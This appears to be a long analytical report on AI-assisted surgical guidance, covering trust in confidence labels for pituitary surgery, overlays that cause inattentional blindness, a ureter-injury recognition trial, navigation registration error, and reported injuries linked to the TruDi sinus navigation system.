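The groups did differ on one measure of performance, the spread of their scores when the AI was inaccurate. The middle half of the enhanced group's Dice scores spanned 0.07, compared with 0.21 in the basic group (p = 0.004). If the labels kept some people from making large errors by following a bad outline, that would matter more to patients than a small rise in the average score, because injuries come from the occasional terrible outline.

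But the middle half of the scores leaves out the worst quarter, where the dangerous outlines are. Scores also bunch together when everybody copies the same mediocre outline. The enhanced group's lower trust makes copying less likely but doesn't rule it out. Measuring how closely each person's final outline matched the AI's, as well as the correct one, would show whether they had copied.

### The order of the clips and the bundle of changes

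Both groups saw the clips in the same order, so the order alone cannot explain why one group trusted the AI less, but it does make the difference harder to interpret. The worst clip came fifth, after the AI had been getting steadily worse, and by then the participants had also had more practice and were perhaps more tired. The gradual decline could have warned them that the AI was failing. In an operation, a system may draw 40 good outlines and then put the next one over an artery. A label might matter more in that case, because nothing else has warned the surgeon, or less, because she has stopped reading it.

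The last clip is a small test of whether trust recovers. The AI did better on it than on the fifth clip, and median trust rose by about two-thirds of a point in both groups, so the gap between them stayed the same size. *Calibrating trust in AI-assisted pituitary surgery* treats this gap as a sustained effect, which is reasonable if the last outline was still poor. If the outline was good, earlier errors were still lowering the enhanced group's trust after the AI had improved, which was a step towards disuse. Showing the clips in a random order would have separated the effect of the current outline from that of the previous ones.

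The other problem is that the enhanced group got labels, an explanation and publications all at once, and any of these may have lowered trust. The explanation could have taught people when the model tends to fail, and the publications could have given them a realistic idea of its accuracy. The equal trust on the best clip weakly suggests that the labels were responsible, since general background might be expected to shift trust on every clip, while a label changes from one clip to the next. But an explanation that says the model struggles with blood in the picture would also lower trust only on some clips. To separate the effects of the labels and the explanation, researchers would need four groups, with labels alone, explanation alone, both and neither. The result would matter a lot to a designer who has room on the screen for only one of them, though hardly at all to a hospital that plans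 to adopt the whole package.

In other clinical work, showing uncertainty does not reliably make people more cautious. Nine physicians in *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* trusted AI outlines more when they could see the uncertainty. Four cancer specialists in *Impact of deep learning model uncertainty on manual corrections to auto-segmentation* (2025) tended to leave outlines alone where the display showed little uncertainty, which is sensible if low uncertainty reliably indicates a correct outline. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts saw uncertainty scores but still agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 answers, although the score was misleadingly reassuring on half of those questions.

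### What surgeons want from a confidence label

Surgeons like the idea of confidence labels. Khan, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, showed 47 neurosurgeons one still image with five kinds of added information. The surgeons' two favourites were a coloured map of where the model was certain and a single percentage for each structure, and they ranked both above the plain outline. They did not rank a map of where the model focused significantly above the plain outline, and one surgeon remarked that such a map did not show whether the model was confident.

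They had practical doubts about the percentage. One asked, "is 75% certain good enough to allow you to drill next to carotid?" Another expected to accept 80% if the other scores on the screen were in the 60s and to reject it if they were in the 90s. Even an accurate percentage could mislead surgeons, because nobody has told them what to do with it. Some participants found the coloured map more informative but too cluttered for live surgery.

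The numbers and colours in the survey were made up for illustration, so the rankings show what surgeons would like to see, not how well they would use it. In the trust experiment, the better-informed group did not draw significantly more accurate outlines on average.

### Simulated operations

The group next tried the system in simulated surgery. In *Real-time Computer Vision Assisted Navigation for Endoscopic Pituitary Surgery*, also from June 2026, 19 neurosurgeons (15 trainees and four experts) removed tumours from a realistic model, once with the AI and once without, at least two weeks apart. Surgeons controlled the overlay with a pedal, and the display showed the AI's confidence.

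Scores on a standard rating of surgical technique averaged 17.32 without the AI and 19.79 with it (p = 0.027). Trainees' average rose from 16.60 to 19.20. The paper describes the experts' performance as high and stable, but the averages imply that the four experts improved from about 20.0 to about 22.0, a gain not much smaller than the trainees'. Four people are too few to tell whether that gain was due to chance, so this study is weaker evidence than the 2024 study that only beginners benefit.

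The AI helped surgeons, but they rated their workload 19% higher with it (26.42 against 22.26, p = 0.014). An outline and a percentage are two more things to read while operating, and a surgeon who is short of attention may stop checking the AI's guidance before dropping anything else. The trial compared the whole system with no system, so it can't show whether the confidence figures helped enough to justify their share of the extra workload.

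### The first patients

The first operation on a patient took place in May 2026, according to The Next Web's *London surgeons remove brain tumour in first AI-assisted operation of its kind*. Khan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *First-in-human evaluation of real-time pixel-level AI-assisted anatomical segmentation*, report on eight patients, all under one senior surgeon and his team. The system worked in six of the operations. In the other two, on the same day, the computer failed to restart properly and the surgeons operated without it. (An earlier version of the study, *Computer Vision for Real-Time Anatomical Navigation in Neurosurgery*, covers six patients and four successful uses.)

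To keep the AI out of the way, the team left the surgeon's usual monitor unchanged and showed the outlines on a second one. That display was off until someone on the surgical team pressed a foot pedal, and pressing it again removed the outlines. Another pedal controlled the confidence percentage, which appeared beside the structure's name, as in "Sella: 92%". Because the display is off by default, surgeons can also form their own view of the anatomy first, as participants in the trust experiment had to do.

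In the first operation, the software's outline of the sella, which marks the safe place to enter, extended over a carotid artery, the most dangerous area in the field. The patient had no surgical complications, and the observers counted no distractions. Reviewers who watched the video gave the surgeon 29 out of 30 for technique in that phase, the highest score of the series. Before the next successful use, the team changed the model and added outlines for the carotids.

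The new outlines also had problems. In one patient the software marked only the centre of the bulge over the artery, and in another both the sella and the carotid outlines were only partly correct. Instruments passing in front of the camera distorted the overlay. In testing before the trial, the model had a Dice score of 86.4% for the sella but only 21.8% for the carotids, and it found less than a seventh of the carotid area in the test images. A surgeon could very easily have made an omission error by assuming that unmarked bone was free of arteries. The team retrained the model during the series, and by the last patient the carotid outlines were more accurate and steadier.

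Would the confidence percentage have warned anyone about the first outline? The way the system calculates it gives some reason for doubt. For each point in the picture, the model estimates the probability that the point belongs to the sella. The percentage is the average of those probabilities over the area the model has labelled as sella, smoothed over time so that it doesn't flicker. Suppose nine-tenths of that area is correct, with an average probability of 0.98, and one-tenth lies over the artery, with an average of 0.55. The display would read:

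0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.937, or about 94%

The surgeon sees a score of 94% even though the model is close to guessing about the part that matters. A coloured map would show the weak edge, which is a good argument for using one, although surgeons found it cluttered. The average also leaves out anything the model failed to mark, so a piece of artery it missed completely does not lower the score for the carotids. The score measures how ambiguous the image is to the model rather than how familiar it is, so the model may be confident and wrong about anatomy unlike anything in its training images. Khan and colleagues describe the percentage as an indication of the model's confidence rather than a direct measure of accuracy, and they leave the question of how surgeons' trust changes with it to later studies.

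The absence of harm in the first operation is reassuring mainly about the precautions taken. The surgeon had checked some of the images used to train the model, and his team had practised with the system on a simulator and been briefed on its limits. They used it when they would normally turn to navigation and Doppler. Its purpose was training and education, and they did not rely on it to decide where to cut. Most other surgeons who use this software will be easier to mislead. Six uses without a complication from the AI are also statistically compatible with a true complication rate as high as 39%.

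In a review from the same group, *Artificial intelligence in pituitary surgery*, Hudson, Khan and colleagues (2026) accept that little is yet known about the safety and reliability of such tools. The next stage is a larger series at the same hospital with more surgical teams. Patient.info's summary of the trial's registration gives a target of 30 patients and an estimated finish in January 2029. The group eventually wants the system to support decisions during the operation, once it is accurate and consistent enough. Surgeons would then have a reason to act on the outline, so the percentage beside it would matter more than it has so far.

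## Overlays that draw attention away from other dangers

In the first patient operation with the pituitary software, the outline was dangerous because it ran over an artery. A correctly placed outline can also be dangerous if the surgeon attends to it so closely that she misses something else. For example, a surgeon might keep her instrument well clear of a marked duct that has to stay intact, but not notice that she is burning the bowel at the edge of the picture.

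Inattentional blindness is failing to see something in plain view because attention is on something else. In the best-known demonstration, people count basketball passes in a video, and about half fail to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the game. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched lung scans for small growths. The last set of scans contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average growth. Twenty of the radiologists missed it, although more than half of those 20 had looked straight at it.

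Inattentional blindness differs slightly from automation bias. A surgeon who sees tissue and assumes it is safe because the overlay didn't mark it has made an omission error. In inattentional blindness, the surgeon never notices the tissue and so assumes nothing about it. The patient is no better off, but a reminder that the overlay is incomplete seems more likely to correct the mistaken assumption than to help the surgeon notice the tissue.

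Hospitals probably can't solve the problem by choosing attentive surgeons. Hults and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 74 samples in which standard tests of cognitive ability barely predicted who would notice an unexpected object, although such tests do predict how well people divide their attention between things they expect.

### The screw and the optic nerve

*Surgeons blinded by enhanced navigation* (Dixon, Daly and colleagues, 2013) tested whether an overlay makes surgeons miss things. The researchers asked 32 ear, nose and throat surgeons and trainees to steer an endoscope (a thin camera) to a target in a model cadaver. Seventeen saw the ordinary camera picture. The other 15 used augmented reality, which added outlines of structures such as the carotid arteries and the optic nerves to the same picture.

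The researchers had also put two things in the sinuses that they didn't mention beforehand, a loose screw and an optic nerve that hung down into the sinus, where an instrument could injure it. The surgeons with the overlay steered more accurately, but only one of the 15 noticed either one. Twelve of the 17 with the ordinary picture noticed at least one. A gap that wide would arise by chance about three times in 10,000.

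Hults and colleagues doubt that this experiment cleanly measures inattentional blindness. Their definition requires the object to be wholly unexpected, and someone who has spotted a screw may start looking for other oddities. This is a fair objection to the separate figures for the screw and the nerve, but it is weaker against the count of people who noticed at least one of the two, because everyone's first sighting was unexpected.

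They also object to the questions. Afterwards the researchers asked each surgeon four questions, starting with whether anything had seemed unusual and ending with whether there had been a screw. Only four of the 32 reported anything unusual in answer to the first, so most of the sightings came out under more specific questioning, and the paper doesn't make clear which answer counted as noticing. Leading questions can produce false memories, but both groups answered the same questions, so false memories alone would not easily explain the gap. More worryingly, a surgeon who recalls a screw only when asked about screws would probably not have acted on it during an operation.

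Other researchers have since run similar experiments. The table shows how many people noticed each unexpected object in the four surgical studies that Hults and colleagues found, with the different styles of overlay combined.

| Experiment | Unexpected object | No guidance | Guidance on a separate screen | Overlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dixon, 2013 | Screw | 7 of 17 | not tested | 1 of 15 |
| | Optic nerve | 7 of 17 | not tested | 0 of 15 |
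| Dixon, 2014 | Screw | not tested | 15 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| | Optic nerve | not tested | 0 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Marcus | Surgical clip | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 10 of 30 |
| Hughes-Hallett | Swab at the edge | 7 of 24 | not tested | 12 of 49 |
| | Suture in the centre | 22 of 24 | not tested | 44 of 49 |

Marcus and colleagues had medical students and junior doctors with no endoscopy experience use a probe to look for a bulging artery in a model head. Every kind of guidance made them faster and more precise, but less likely to notice a surgical clip. Nine of the ten participants without guidance saw the clip, compared with 14 of the 40 with guidance. The groups of ten are too small to rank the types of display, but the overall drop is too large to attribute to chance.

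### The experiment that found no effect

Hughes-Hallett and colleagues, by contrast, found that overlays did not significantly affect whether viewers noticed other objects in the picture. They showed 73 surgeons and surgical residents a video of a robotic kidney operation with no overlay, a wireframe overlay or a solid one. A swab lay at the edge of the picture and a suture in the middle. About a quarter of the viewers noticed the swab, and about nine in ten noticed the suture.

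The number of tasks did make a difference. Of the 39 viewers who had to count the movements of two instruments, 3 saw the swab, compared with 16 of the 34 who simply watched. The researchers suggest that the overlays in earlier experiments did harm by giving people more to do, since Dixon's surgeons had to keep a tracked probe in view of the navigation camera while they steered. If so, the extra workload that surgeons reported with the pituitary software is a concern even when its outlines are accurate.

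Another explanation is that the people watching the video didn't need the overlay. Dixon's surgeons used the outlines to navigate, so they had a reason to keep looking at them, but someone counting instrument movements can ignore a wireframe drawn over a kidney. If so, the experiment shows that coloured lines don't make people miss other things just by being on the screen, but it provides little evidence about whether surgeons who navigate by the lines miss things.

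The null result is also imprecise. With an overlay, the 95% interval for the change in detection of the swab runs from a fall of about 26 percentage points to a rise of about 17. That rules out anything close to the 64-point gap in Dixon's 2013 experiment, but not a smaller loss that would matter in an operating room.

### Moving the guidance off the surgeon's view

In 2014, Dixon and colleagues tested whether surgeons would notice more if the overlay were moved off the anatomy. Of 50 ear, nose and throat surgeons and experienced residents, half had the overlay on their only display, and half had a plain endoscopic picture with the navigation information on a second monitor. Both groups steered equally well, but 60% of those with two monitors noticed the screw, compared with 32% of those with the overlay. With 25 people in each group, that difference is of borderline statistical significance.

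None of the 25 people using the second monitor noticed the drooping optic nerve. Hults and colleagues suggest that the nerve was less conspicuous than in the earlier experiment. Still, a drooping optic nerve is the more serious surprise because the patient could lose their sight, whereas a loose screw is mainly an oddity. The experiment had no group without guidance, so it can't show whether people using the second monitor noticed less than they would have without guidance. In the Marcus experiment, a separate screen does seem to have made people notice less, because only four of the ten people using one saw the clip.

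*Perfect registration leads to imperfect performance*, a 2019 randomized trial, gives stronger evidence about placement because it measured surgical mistakes. Thirty-six experienced surgeons removed a gallbladder on a simulator, then did three more operations with an overlay, a guidance image beside the operative view, or no guidance. The overlay lined up perfectly with the anatomy, which can't be guaranteed in an operating room. The image at the side was not aligned, so the surgeons had to match it to the anatomy themselves.

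Both kinds of guidance led to significantly fewer perforations and serious complications than operating without guidance. Surgeons caused fewer of both with the image at the side than with the overlay, and found it less distracting. Dissecting the triangle of tissue that they have to clear for the critical view of safety also took longest with the overlay.

A perfect overlay was better than no guidance but worse than a plain picture next to the monitor. The overlay may have covered tissue the surgeons needed to see. Another possible reason is that surgeons have to study the anatomy to match an unaligned picture to the patient, whereas an aligned overlay lets them skip this. The trial can't show which explanation is right. It also didn't test whether surgeons noticed anything unexpected, so it is evidence about distraction and harm more than about inattentional blindness as psychologists define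 it.

Birlo, Edwards and colleagues (2022), in *Utility of optical see-through head mounted displays in augmented reality-assisted surgery*, reviewed 91 studies of headsets that project images onto the surgeon's view of the patient. They warn that even an accurate overlay could slow a surgeon's response to an emergency such as bleeding, and they mention a proposal to show a correctly oriented model near the operative site rather than over it. Guidance on a separate screen loses the headsets' main advantage, which is that surgeons don't have to look away from the patient. On present evidence, the separate screen still seems worthwhile, at least for guidance that a surgeon consults now and then. The pituitary team's second monitor fits that evidence fairly well.

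### Real injuries on video

An overlay can also direct attention to a danger that surgeons would otherwise miss. The best evidence is *AI‐Assisted Recognition of Actual Ureteral and Pancreatic Injuries in Laparoscopic Colorectal Surgery*, a trial in which 150 Japanese surgeons watched recordings of bowel operations. Half of them, chosen at random, saw the videos with anatomy highlighted in colour by EUREKA, a commercial program.

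Three of the five videos showed an injury. In two, the surgeon had damaged a ureter, one of the tubes that carry urine from the kidneys to the bladder. Ureters are thin and easy to confuse with the tissue around them, and surgeons injure a ureter in roughly 0.3% to 1.5% of colorectal operations. One of the two ureter injuries happened in an apparently routine case, and nobody knew until two days later. The other happened during a difficult dissection, and the surgeon realised later in the operation. The third injury was to the pancreas, and doctors diagnosed it only after surgery. The other two videos showed similar dissections without an injury.

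Each viewer watched each video once, at normal speed, and clicked when they thought an injury had occurred. They then chose the type of injury from a list, and could add an injury at the end if they had missed the moment. The researchers separately counted the viewers who clicked during the 10 to 18 seconds when the damage was being done.

| Injury | Recognised at all, without and with overlay | Recognised as it happened, without and with overlay |
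|---|---|---|
| Ureter, routine operation | 22.7%, 40.0% | 5.3%, 20.0% |
| Ureter, difficult operation | 28.0%, 50.7% | 4.0%, 18.7% |
| Pancreas | 70.7%, 77.3% | 32.0%, 32.0% |

The improvements for both ureters were statistically significant, but the difference for the pancreas was not (p = 0.352). The overlay did not produce more false alarms. Across the two videos without an injury, viewers with the overlay wrongly reported an injury 18 times out of 150, and viewers without the overlay did so 22 times.

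These are large gains on injuries that surgeons had missed in real operations, but many injuries still went unseen. Even with the ureter in colour and instructions to look for problems, four out of five viewers failed to spot the damage as it happened, when spotting it matters most for prevention. Finding an injury before the end of the operation is also valuable, because the surgeon can repair it then.

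Some of the improvement may have come from the way viewers answered, which was to choose from a list of six types of injury. In the ureter videos, the overlay coloured the ureter, so a viewer who sensed that something had gone wrong, without knowing what, had a hint about which type to choose. The hint can't account for all of the improvement, since viewers with the overlay were also more likely to click at the right moment. The trial had no comparison group with another visual cue, and the researchers did not track viewers' eyes, as others have in colonoscopy, so they can't say whether the colour helped viewers understand the anatomy or just drew their attention to one part of the screen.

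Among certified surgeons, who had passed a national assessment of laparoscopic skill, 84.6% (22 of 26) recognised the injury in the pancreas video without the overlay and 70.4% (19 of 27) recognised it with the overlay. That fall is not significant. Among surgeons without the certificate, recognition rose from 63.3% without the overlay to 81.3% with it. The difference between the two groups' responses to the overlay is significant (p = 0.035), but the researchers ran several such comparisons without correcting for their number, and all the data came from a single video.

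The paper suggests that an overlay might interfere with how an experienced surgeon searches an image, but calls the idea speculative. It is plausible enough to test. But on the two ureter videos, certified surgeons scored slightly higher with the overlay.

One of the trial's authors works for Anaut, the company that makes EUREKA, and the lead author previously received research funding from it. Anaut did not fund this trial, and its employee took no part in the statistical analysis or in judging the outcomes.

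### Dangers inside and outside the overlay

EUREKA's overlay helped surgeons see injured ureters, whereas Dixon's stopped others from seeing a screw. The simplest explanation is that EUREKA coloured the structure in danger, while Dixon's overlay did not mark the screw. Colour draws attention to whatever it marks and away from the rest of the view.

A study of stomach cancer surgery, in which the overlay marked the structures that mattered for each task, fits this account. Ishibayashi, Inaki and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence–based anatomical recognition improves surgeon decision-making during robotic gastrectomy*, asked 20 surgeons to draw where they would cut the membrane beside the pancreas. A misplaced cut there can injure the pancreas. When the overlay coloured the pancreas and nearby vessels, the odds that experts would rate a line as unsafe fell by three-quarters. The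 surgeons always drew their unaided line first, so a second look at the same case may have contributed. In a separate test that balanced the order, surgeons found an important artery 9.5 seconds sooner with the overlay, though they found it every time with or without it.

Surgeons may sometimes notice a problem outside the marked area or miss one inside it. In the routine operation, EUREKA coloured the ureter but not its injured stretch, and the clue that eventually appeared was urine leaking just beyond the colour. Attention to a marked structure can apparently extend to its surroundings. By contrast, Dixon's overlay included outlines of the optic nerves, but none of the 15 surgeons using it noticed that one was hanging into the sinus, so an outline can show where a nerve is without prompting surgeons to question its position.

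The instructions also differed, which may matter as much as the position of the danger. EUREKA's viewers knew that some videos contained injuries, and their only task was to look for them. Dixon's surgeons were trying to reach a target and expected nothing else. By Hults and colleagues' standard, the EUREKA trial did not test inattentional blindness, because its viewers were expecting injuries. A surgeon in the middle of an operation is somewhere between these two situations, because she knows that injuries happen but is mostly thinking about the next cut.

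A rough calculation shows how much depends on the size of the loss outside the overlay. Let g be the gain in the chance of noticing a danger that the overlay marks, and l the loss for a danger that it doesn't. If a share s of all dangers is unmarked, the overlay makes no difference on average when:

s = g / (g + l)

The average gain in the two ureter videos is about 20 percentage points. The loss in Dixon's 2013 result for the screw is about 34 points, and with those figures the overlay does more harm than good once more than 37% of dangers lie outside it. The loss in the Hughes-Hallett result for the swab is about 5 points, which raises the threshold to about 80%. These figures come from different people doing different tasks, so neither threshold is a forecast, and it would be useful to measure the gain and the loss in one experiment, which none of these researchers did. This would be fairly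 easy with the EUREKA videos. Researchers could colour the ureter as before but include an operation in which the surgeon injures the bowel.

None of these experiments tested an overlay that marks the wrong structure, as the mock suggestions did in the Morais study of gallbladder surgery. *Perfect registration leads to imperfect performance* excluded errors by design. The researchers in the EUREKA trial did not measure how accurately the software coloured the ureters and pancreases in their five videos. A related ureter model, built for hysterectomies, had a Dice score of about 0.51, and an earlier version of the pancreas model scored 0.61. Thin structures tend to score low even when an overlay is useful, but with scores like these, much of the colour could be in the wrong place.

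If the software coloured a blood vessel as the ureter, the surgeon would face both a wrong recommendation and a distraction. She might carefully protect the vessel and cut the ureter. Seeing the real ureter a centimetre away could correct her, but it would be in the part of the picture she had least reason to look at.

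## The TruDi sinus navigation system: reported injuries and disputed causes

TruDi is a surgical navigation system for operations on the sinuses, the air spaces in the bones of the face and skull. In 2021 Acclarent, the company that sold it, added machine learning to the software. Two patients who had strokes after operations with TruDi have since sued, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries, which the companies deny. These cases involve real harm to patients, unlike the gallbladder experiment, which used mock suggestions, but there is much less evidence about the cause.

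### From the scan to the screen

A navigation system has to get five things right, and the picture can look normal when any one of them is wrong.

Navigation starts with a scan, which patients usually have hours or days before surgery. The scan consists of slices, and *Errors according to the number of registered markers*, a study of navigation in jaw surgery, lists slice thickness among the settings that can introduce errors. If the slices are too thick, a thin wall of bone may look blurred or slightly out of place. The patient's tissue may also have changed since the scan.

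The computer then has to work out how the scan lines up with the patient on the table, a step called registration. *Image-to-Patient Registration in Computer-Assisted Surgery of Head and Neck* (Taleb, Guigou and colleagues, 2023) describes four ways to do it. The surgeon can touch landmarks, such as the tip of the nose and the corners of the eyes, with a tracked pointer and mark the same points on the scan. She can do the same with markers that staff stuck to the skin or screwed into the skull before the scan. She can sweep a laser or a probe over the face so that the computer can fit the face's surface to the scan. Software can also match live video to the scan. If the skin has moved or the surgeon touches the wrong spot, the computer slightly misplaces the whole head, and every position it shows afterwards is off too.

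During the operation, cameras or a magnetic field track the instrument and a reference attached to the patient. Metal objects can distort the magnetic field, and people or equipment can block the cameras' view. The reference can also slip. *Navigational Accuracy Errors Associated with Frameless Stereotaxic Navigation Systems* (2017), a warning from the FDA, the US medical device regulator, notes that the system can't immediately detect this. The display still follows the instrument smoothly but shows it in the wrong place.

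Many systems track a sensor or marker further up the instrument and calculate the tip's position from the instrument's shape. If the marker is 150 mm from the tip, a one-degree error in the angle moves the calculated tip by about 2.6 mm. A bent instrument, or the wrong dimensions in the software, can make the calculated position wrong even when the tracking is perfect. In its warning, the FDA also says that the system may not be able to predict the position of flexible or asymmetrical instruments.

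Finally, the software has to display the result correctly. In November 2021, Medtronic sent hospitals a correction notice about its navigation software for brain biopsies. According to the FDA, the gauge showing the needle's depth could go out of sync with the rest of the screen.

### Calculating the error at the target

People who mark a point on a scan or a patient always miss the true spot by a little. *Image Registration*, a textbook chapter, calls this the fiducial localization error, or FLE (a fiducial is a landmark or marker used for matching). What matters to the patient is the target registration error, or TRE, the distance between where the system places the target and where it really is. Fitzpatrick, West and Maurer (1998), in *Predicting error in rigid-body, point-based registration*, gave the standard formula that connects them:

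TRE² ≈ (FLE² / N) × [1 + ⅓ × (d₁²/f₁² + d₂²/f₂² + d₃²/f₃²)]

Here TRE² and FLE² are the average squared errors to expect, and N is the number of points. The three terms in the inner bracket correspond to the principal axes of the set of points, which are three perpendicular lines through its centre. For each axis, d is the target's distance from it and f is the typical (root mean square) distance of the points from it.

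Suppose a surgeon matches four markers at the corners of an 80 mm square on the patient's face, with a localization error of 2 mm. The target is in a sinus 80 mm straight behind the centre of the square. One axis runs straight back through the target, so its term is zero. The target is 80 mm from each of the other two axes, and the markers are 40 mm from them:

TRE² ≈ (2² / 4) × [1 + ⅓ × (80²/40² + 80²/40² + 0)] = 1 × (1 + 8/3) ≈ 3.67

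The expected error at the target is the square root of that, about 1.9 mm. At the centre of the square, on the surface of the face, it is 1.0 mm. If the markers form a 40 mm square instead, the target error rises to about 3.4 mm, because a small tilt in a narrow set of markers becomes a large shift deep in the head. Taleb and colleagues note that surgeons consider errors above 2 mm unacceptable in needle-guided brain procedures, so marker spacing could determine whether navigation is accurate enough.

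The formula also shows that the usual check against a visible landmark can miss an error. A landmark near the front of the nose may line up well when the display is several millimetres off at the back of the sinuses. A landmark close to the target is a better check, if the surgeon can see one.

The formula assumes a rigid head and random localization errors, and it leaves out errors in tracking, in calculating the tip's position and in the display. It applies only to point-based matching. TruDi may use a different method, in which case these numbers do not describe it, but a small tilt in the match would still cause a larger error farther from the matched area.

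### Why a good match can be wrong

After matching the patient to the scan, a navigation system may show how closely the points on the two fit. Engineers call the remaining mismatch the fiducial registration error (FRE). The FRE measures the fit at the markers, so it does not measure how accurate the display is at the target.

*Fiducial detection and registration for 3D IMRT QA with organ‐specific dose information*, a paper on checking radiotherapy doses, gives a formula for the mismatch to expect:

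FRE² = ((N − 2) / N) × FLE²

With four markers and a localization error of 2 mm, the expected mismatch is about 1.4 mm for both the 80 mm square and the 40 mm square. The expected error at the target, however, is 1.9 mm with the 80 mm square and 3.4 mm with the 40 mm square.

The mismatch also doesn't show which patients have a bad match. *Fiducial registration error and target registration error are uncorrelated* (Fitzpatrick, 2009) found in computer simulations that the mismatch contains no information about the error at the target for a given patient, and concluded that surgeons should stop using it to judge accuracy.

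The way matching works helps explain this result. The computer shifts and turns the scan until the points fit as well as possible. If the surgeon happens to touch all four markers 3 mm too far to the left, the computer shifts the scan 3 mm to the left and reports a perfect fit. The match hides errors that look like a movement of the whole head, even though they displace the target. Errors that move the markers in different directions show up as a mismatch. When the errors are random, the size of the hidden part does not predict the size of the visible part. In *Derivation of expected registration error for point-based rigid-body registration* (1998), Fitzpatrick, West and Maurer also showed that accuracy is generally worst near the markers that appear best aligned.

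The problem also occurs outside simulations. Shamir and Joskowicz (2009), in *Worst-case analysis of target localization errors in fiducial-based rigid body registration*, note that clinicians have seen large differences between the mismatch and the true error at the target. *Geometrical analysis of registration errors in point-based rigid-body registration using invariants* (2011) found that even the estimate from the 1998 formula cannot always substitute for the true error.

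Yet eight years after Fitzpatrick's advice, the FDA was telling surgeons that, when the system prompted them, they should proceed only if its estimate of registration error met their clinical needs. That advice is sound if the estimate refers to the target, but it could mislead if the estimate is only the mismatch, because a small mismatch can be falsely reassuring. A very large mismatch is still worth investigating, since someone may have touched the wrong landmark.

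An experimental system in *Visual display for surgical targeting* draws ellipses around the instrument tip and the target to show the estimated error at each. The ellipses resemble confidence labels and are more useful than a single score for the whole match. But the estimate covers only errors in the matching, so if the reference slipped during surgery, the ellipses would move to the wrong place and stay small.

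### Navigation errors without AI

In June 2017, before TruDi reached the market, the FDA warned surgeons that navigation errors had led to deaths, life-threatening injuries and abandoned operations. It listed six sources of error: faulty software or hardware, mistakes in using a complicated system, incompatible instruments, tissue that moves, poor matching or tracking, and poor scans. It did not blame AI, and it believed that no system was more dangerous than the others and that the benefits of navigation still outweighed the risks.

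The FDA's main advice was to check accuracy repeatedly during the operation, and to stop relying on the system if it still looked wrong after troubleshooting. Although this advice was about equipment, it addresses the same risk as advice on automation bias, because a surgeon who checks the display only at the start could miss an error if the reference slips an hour later.

Two cases from the same period show how hard it is to trace an injury to its cause. AORN's *FDA Recalls Brainlab's Cranial Image-Guided Surgery System* describes a recall of every version of the company's brain navigation software before version 3.0, because the display might not match the patient's anatomy. The recall was in the FDA's most serious class. In the other case, the FDA had 196 reports of problems with a Medtronic tracker, including two deaths and 34 serious injuries. Both patients who died had undergone procedures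 with another company's instruments, which the FDA had not cleared for use with the tracker, but according to RAPS, an organisation for specialists in medical regulation, the FDA could not tell from the reports whether those instruments had contributed.

Errors like those patients now allege occurred long before TruDi included machine learning. This makes the allegations believable, but it also makes it harder to blame the AI, because a wrong position on the screen has many ordinary explanations.

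### TruDi's record before and after 2021

TruDi had been on sale for about three years when Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced the new software as "a leap forward". According to Reuters' February 2026 investigation, *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury before the announcement, and has received at least 100 unconfirmed reports of malfunctions and adverse events since. The reports describe injuries to at least ten people between late 2021 and November 2025.

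Most of those injury reports allege that TruDi gave surgeons the wrong location for their instruments inside the patient's head. In one, fluid from around the brain leaked from a patient's nose. In another, a surgeon punctured the base of the skull by mistake. Two more describe patients who had strokes after damage to a major artery.

Reports rose roughly ninefold, from eight in three years (fewer than three a year) to 100 in about four years (25 a year). Nobody has published how many operations surgeons did with TruDi in either period, so the change in reports per operation is unknown. That rate would not have changed if surgeons used TruDi nine times as often after 2021, but it would have risen more than fourfold if use only doubled. Chance alone is unlikely to explain such a large increase, but higher sales, new instruments and greater willingness to report could each account for some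 of it.

The FDA cautions that these reports often lack detail, that several may describe one incident, and that they cannot be used alone to assign blame. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent and TruDi in 2024, told Reuters that the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong. It said there was no credible evidence of a causal link between the injuries and either TruDi or its AI. Integra is right that a report can't establish a cause, but it understates what these reports contain, since many include a specific allegation that the system gave a wrong position. Those allegations deserve investigation even though they are unproven.

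Reuters also cited at least 16 reports that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that the device had missed only one abnormal rhythm. It attributed some of the others to problems with displaying data rather than to the AI. Medtronic has an obvious interest in that conclusion and declined to explain each incident fully, but its review is still a good reason not to treat 100 reports about TruDi as 100 failures of TruDi's AI.

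Reuters found at least 1,401 reports filed between 2021 and October 2025 about devices on the FDA's list of 1,357 AI products. At least 115, about 8%, mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. The true share may be higher, because a surgeon who sees an instrument displayed in the wrong place on a screen may not know whether software caused the error.

Recalls are somewhat better evidence, because a company has acknowledged a problem that needs correcting. Researchers at Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale, whose work Reuters cites, linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls. Of those recalls, 43% came less than a year after the FDA authorized the device, about twice the rate for devices authorized under similar rules. This suggests companies are releasing some AI devices too early. But the AI was not necessarily at fault in each case, since a company may recall a device because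 of a bad cable or a misleading label.

The FDA does not require companies to test most AI devices on patients before selling them, and companies can often win authorization by citing an earlier device that had no AI. The agency's ability to examine such products has also shrunk. Sources at the agency told Reuters that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one key unit left or lost their jobs in early 2025. A government spokesman replied that the FDA applies the same rigorous standards to AI devices as to any other product and is still recruiting.

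### The two strokes

Both lawsuits concern balloon sinuplasty, in which a surgeon inflates a small balloon to widen a sinus opening so that the sinus drains better. Marc Dean performed both operations in Texas.

Erin Ralph had her operation on 23 June 2022, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1436* (2026). Her lawsuit alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" Dean, and that damage to a carotid artery led to a blood clot. After she left hospital, she was found to have had a stroke. She spent five days in intensive care, and surgeons removed part of her skull to give her brain room to swell. More than a year later, she still found it hard to walk without a brace.

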